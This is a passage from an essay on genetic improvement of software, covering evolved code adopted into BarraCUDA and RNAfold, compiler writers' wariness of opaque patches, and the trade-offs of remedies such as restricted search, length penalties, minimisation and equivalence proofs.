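Some evolved code has entered ordinary use. *The State and Future of Genetic Improvement* (Langdon, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes several cases discussed at a workshop in Montreal. The owners of BarraCUDA, a program that aligns DNA sequences on graphics processors, accepted evolved C code into the official version and now maintain it in the usual way. The same happened with RNAfold, which predicts how RNA molecules fold. Two automatic bug-fixing systems, one of them at Facebook, have also produced code that people maintain with their normal tools.

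These cases show that programmers will adopt evolved code. However, the evolved code in both programs is source code, which is much easier to take over than machine code. Liou and colleagues also attribute the speed gains in the series of projects that included BarraCUDA almost entirely to tuned settings, such as the number of threads in a block. A maintainer can change a setting back if it causes trouble, without understanding how the search found it.

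One suggestion at the workshop was that compiler writers are uncomfortable with machine learning, particularly if it produces incomprehensible patches. Others thought this was exaggerated. They mentioned a research group in Edinburgh that had considered learned rules for generating faster code, and earlier proposals to use genetic programming to assign values to registers and machine learning to predict branches.

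The second group is right that compiler researchers are open to learning, but its examples don't answer the objection. A learned rule for assigning registers chooses between options that the compiler already knows to be safe, so a bad choice makes the program slower. A bad patch to the compiler itself could make it produce wrong programs for everyone who uses it. Compiler writers could reasonably accept learned rules of this kind and still refuse patches to the compiler.

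Langdon and colleagues also distinguish transparent patches, which will stay in a program alongside human code, from opaque ones, which nobody needs to understand because they won't last. An opaque patch might keep a system running over a weekend until a programmer can repair it properly. This limits maintenance work, but the patch could still do harm in the meantime. For example, a GenProg patch that reopened a security hole would be dangerous even if it ran for only two days.

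The workshop also raised the possibility that a search could maintain code that an earlier search had modified. If it could, people might not need to understand the code as much, but they would depend even more on the tests.

### What each remedy gives up

Opaque code can be avoided by restricting the search to designs that people can read, for example by letting it change only whole source statements or by favouring separate modules. Clune and colleagues' modular networks lost no accuracy, and Kashtan and Alon's modular circuits typically needed only one extra gate. But a search limited to meaningful source changes would probably have missed most of the saving in swaptions, which apparently came from the positions of instructions in memory. Restricting the search therefore sacrifices little when a program wastes work, as SIMCoV did, but a lot when the only savings left depend on quirks of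 the processor.

Rewarding short programs is simpler, since it only requires subtracting a penalty for length. The penalty discourages idle code, but it can also hold the search back, as it did for Nordin and Banzhaf. If the tests are weak, it also favours deleting useful code. SIMCoV is shorter without its boundary check, and a program is shorter after GenProg deletes one of its features. Safety checks are especially vulnerable because most do nothing on ordinary inputs and so look like idle code.

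Minimisation shortens the result of the search without changing the search itself. It removed almost none of the speed-up in the hand-tuned gene-alignment program, but more than half of it in oxDNA, where the gain consisted of many small contributions. Minimisation also keeps edits based on their benefit, regardless of risk, so it would always keep the one that removed SIMCoV's boundary check.

A proof of equivalence gives the firmest guarantee about results, but it works only on small pieces of code and excludes every saving that changes the output. Requiring strict equivalence would have ruled out PowerGAUGE's largest savings, which depended on accepting small errors. A proof would also fail for SIMCoV with its check removed, unless somebody first thought of padding the grid and stated that as a condition.

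The easiest remedy is to answer only the question that safety depends on. Thompson and Layzell did this for the tone circuit when they showed that every high input returns it to the same fixed state, although they never found out how it measures time. The argument that no point reads outside the padded grid is similar, since it would hold even if nobody could explain the rest of the program.

This gives up assurance about everything else. A simulation can stay within its own memory and still calculate the spread of the virus wrongly. Someone also has to know which question to ask, and for SIMCoV the question came up only after a crash. Sometimes the question is clear but can't be answered, as with the deleted synchronisation call. A cautious user would then put the call back and accept a program that runs 4 per cent slower.
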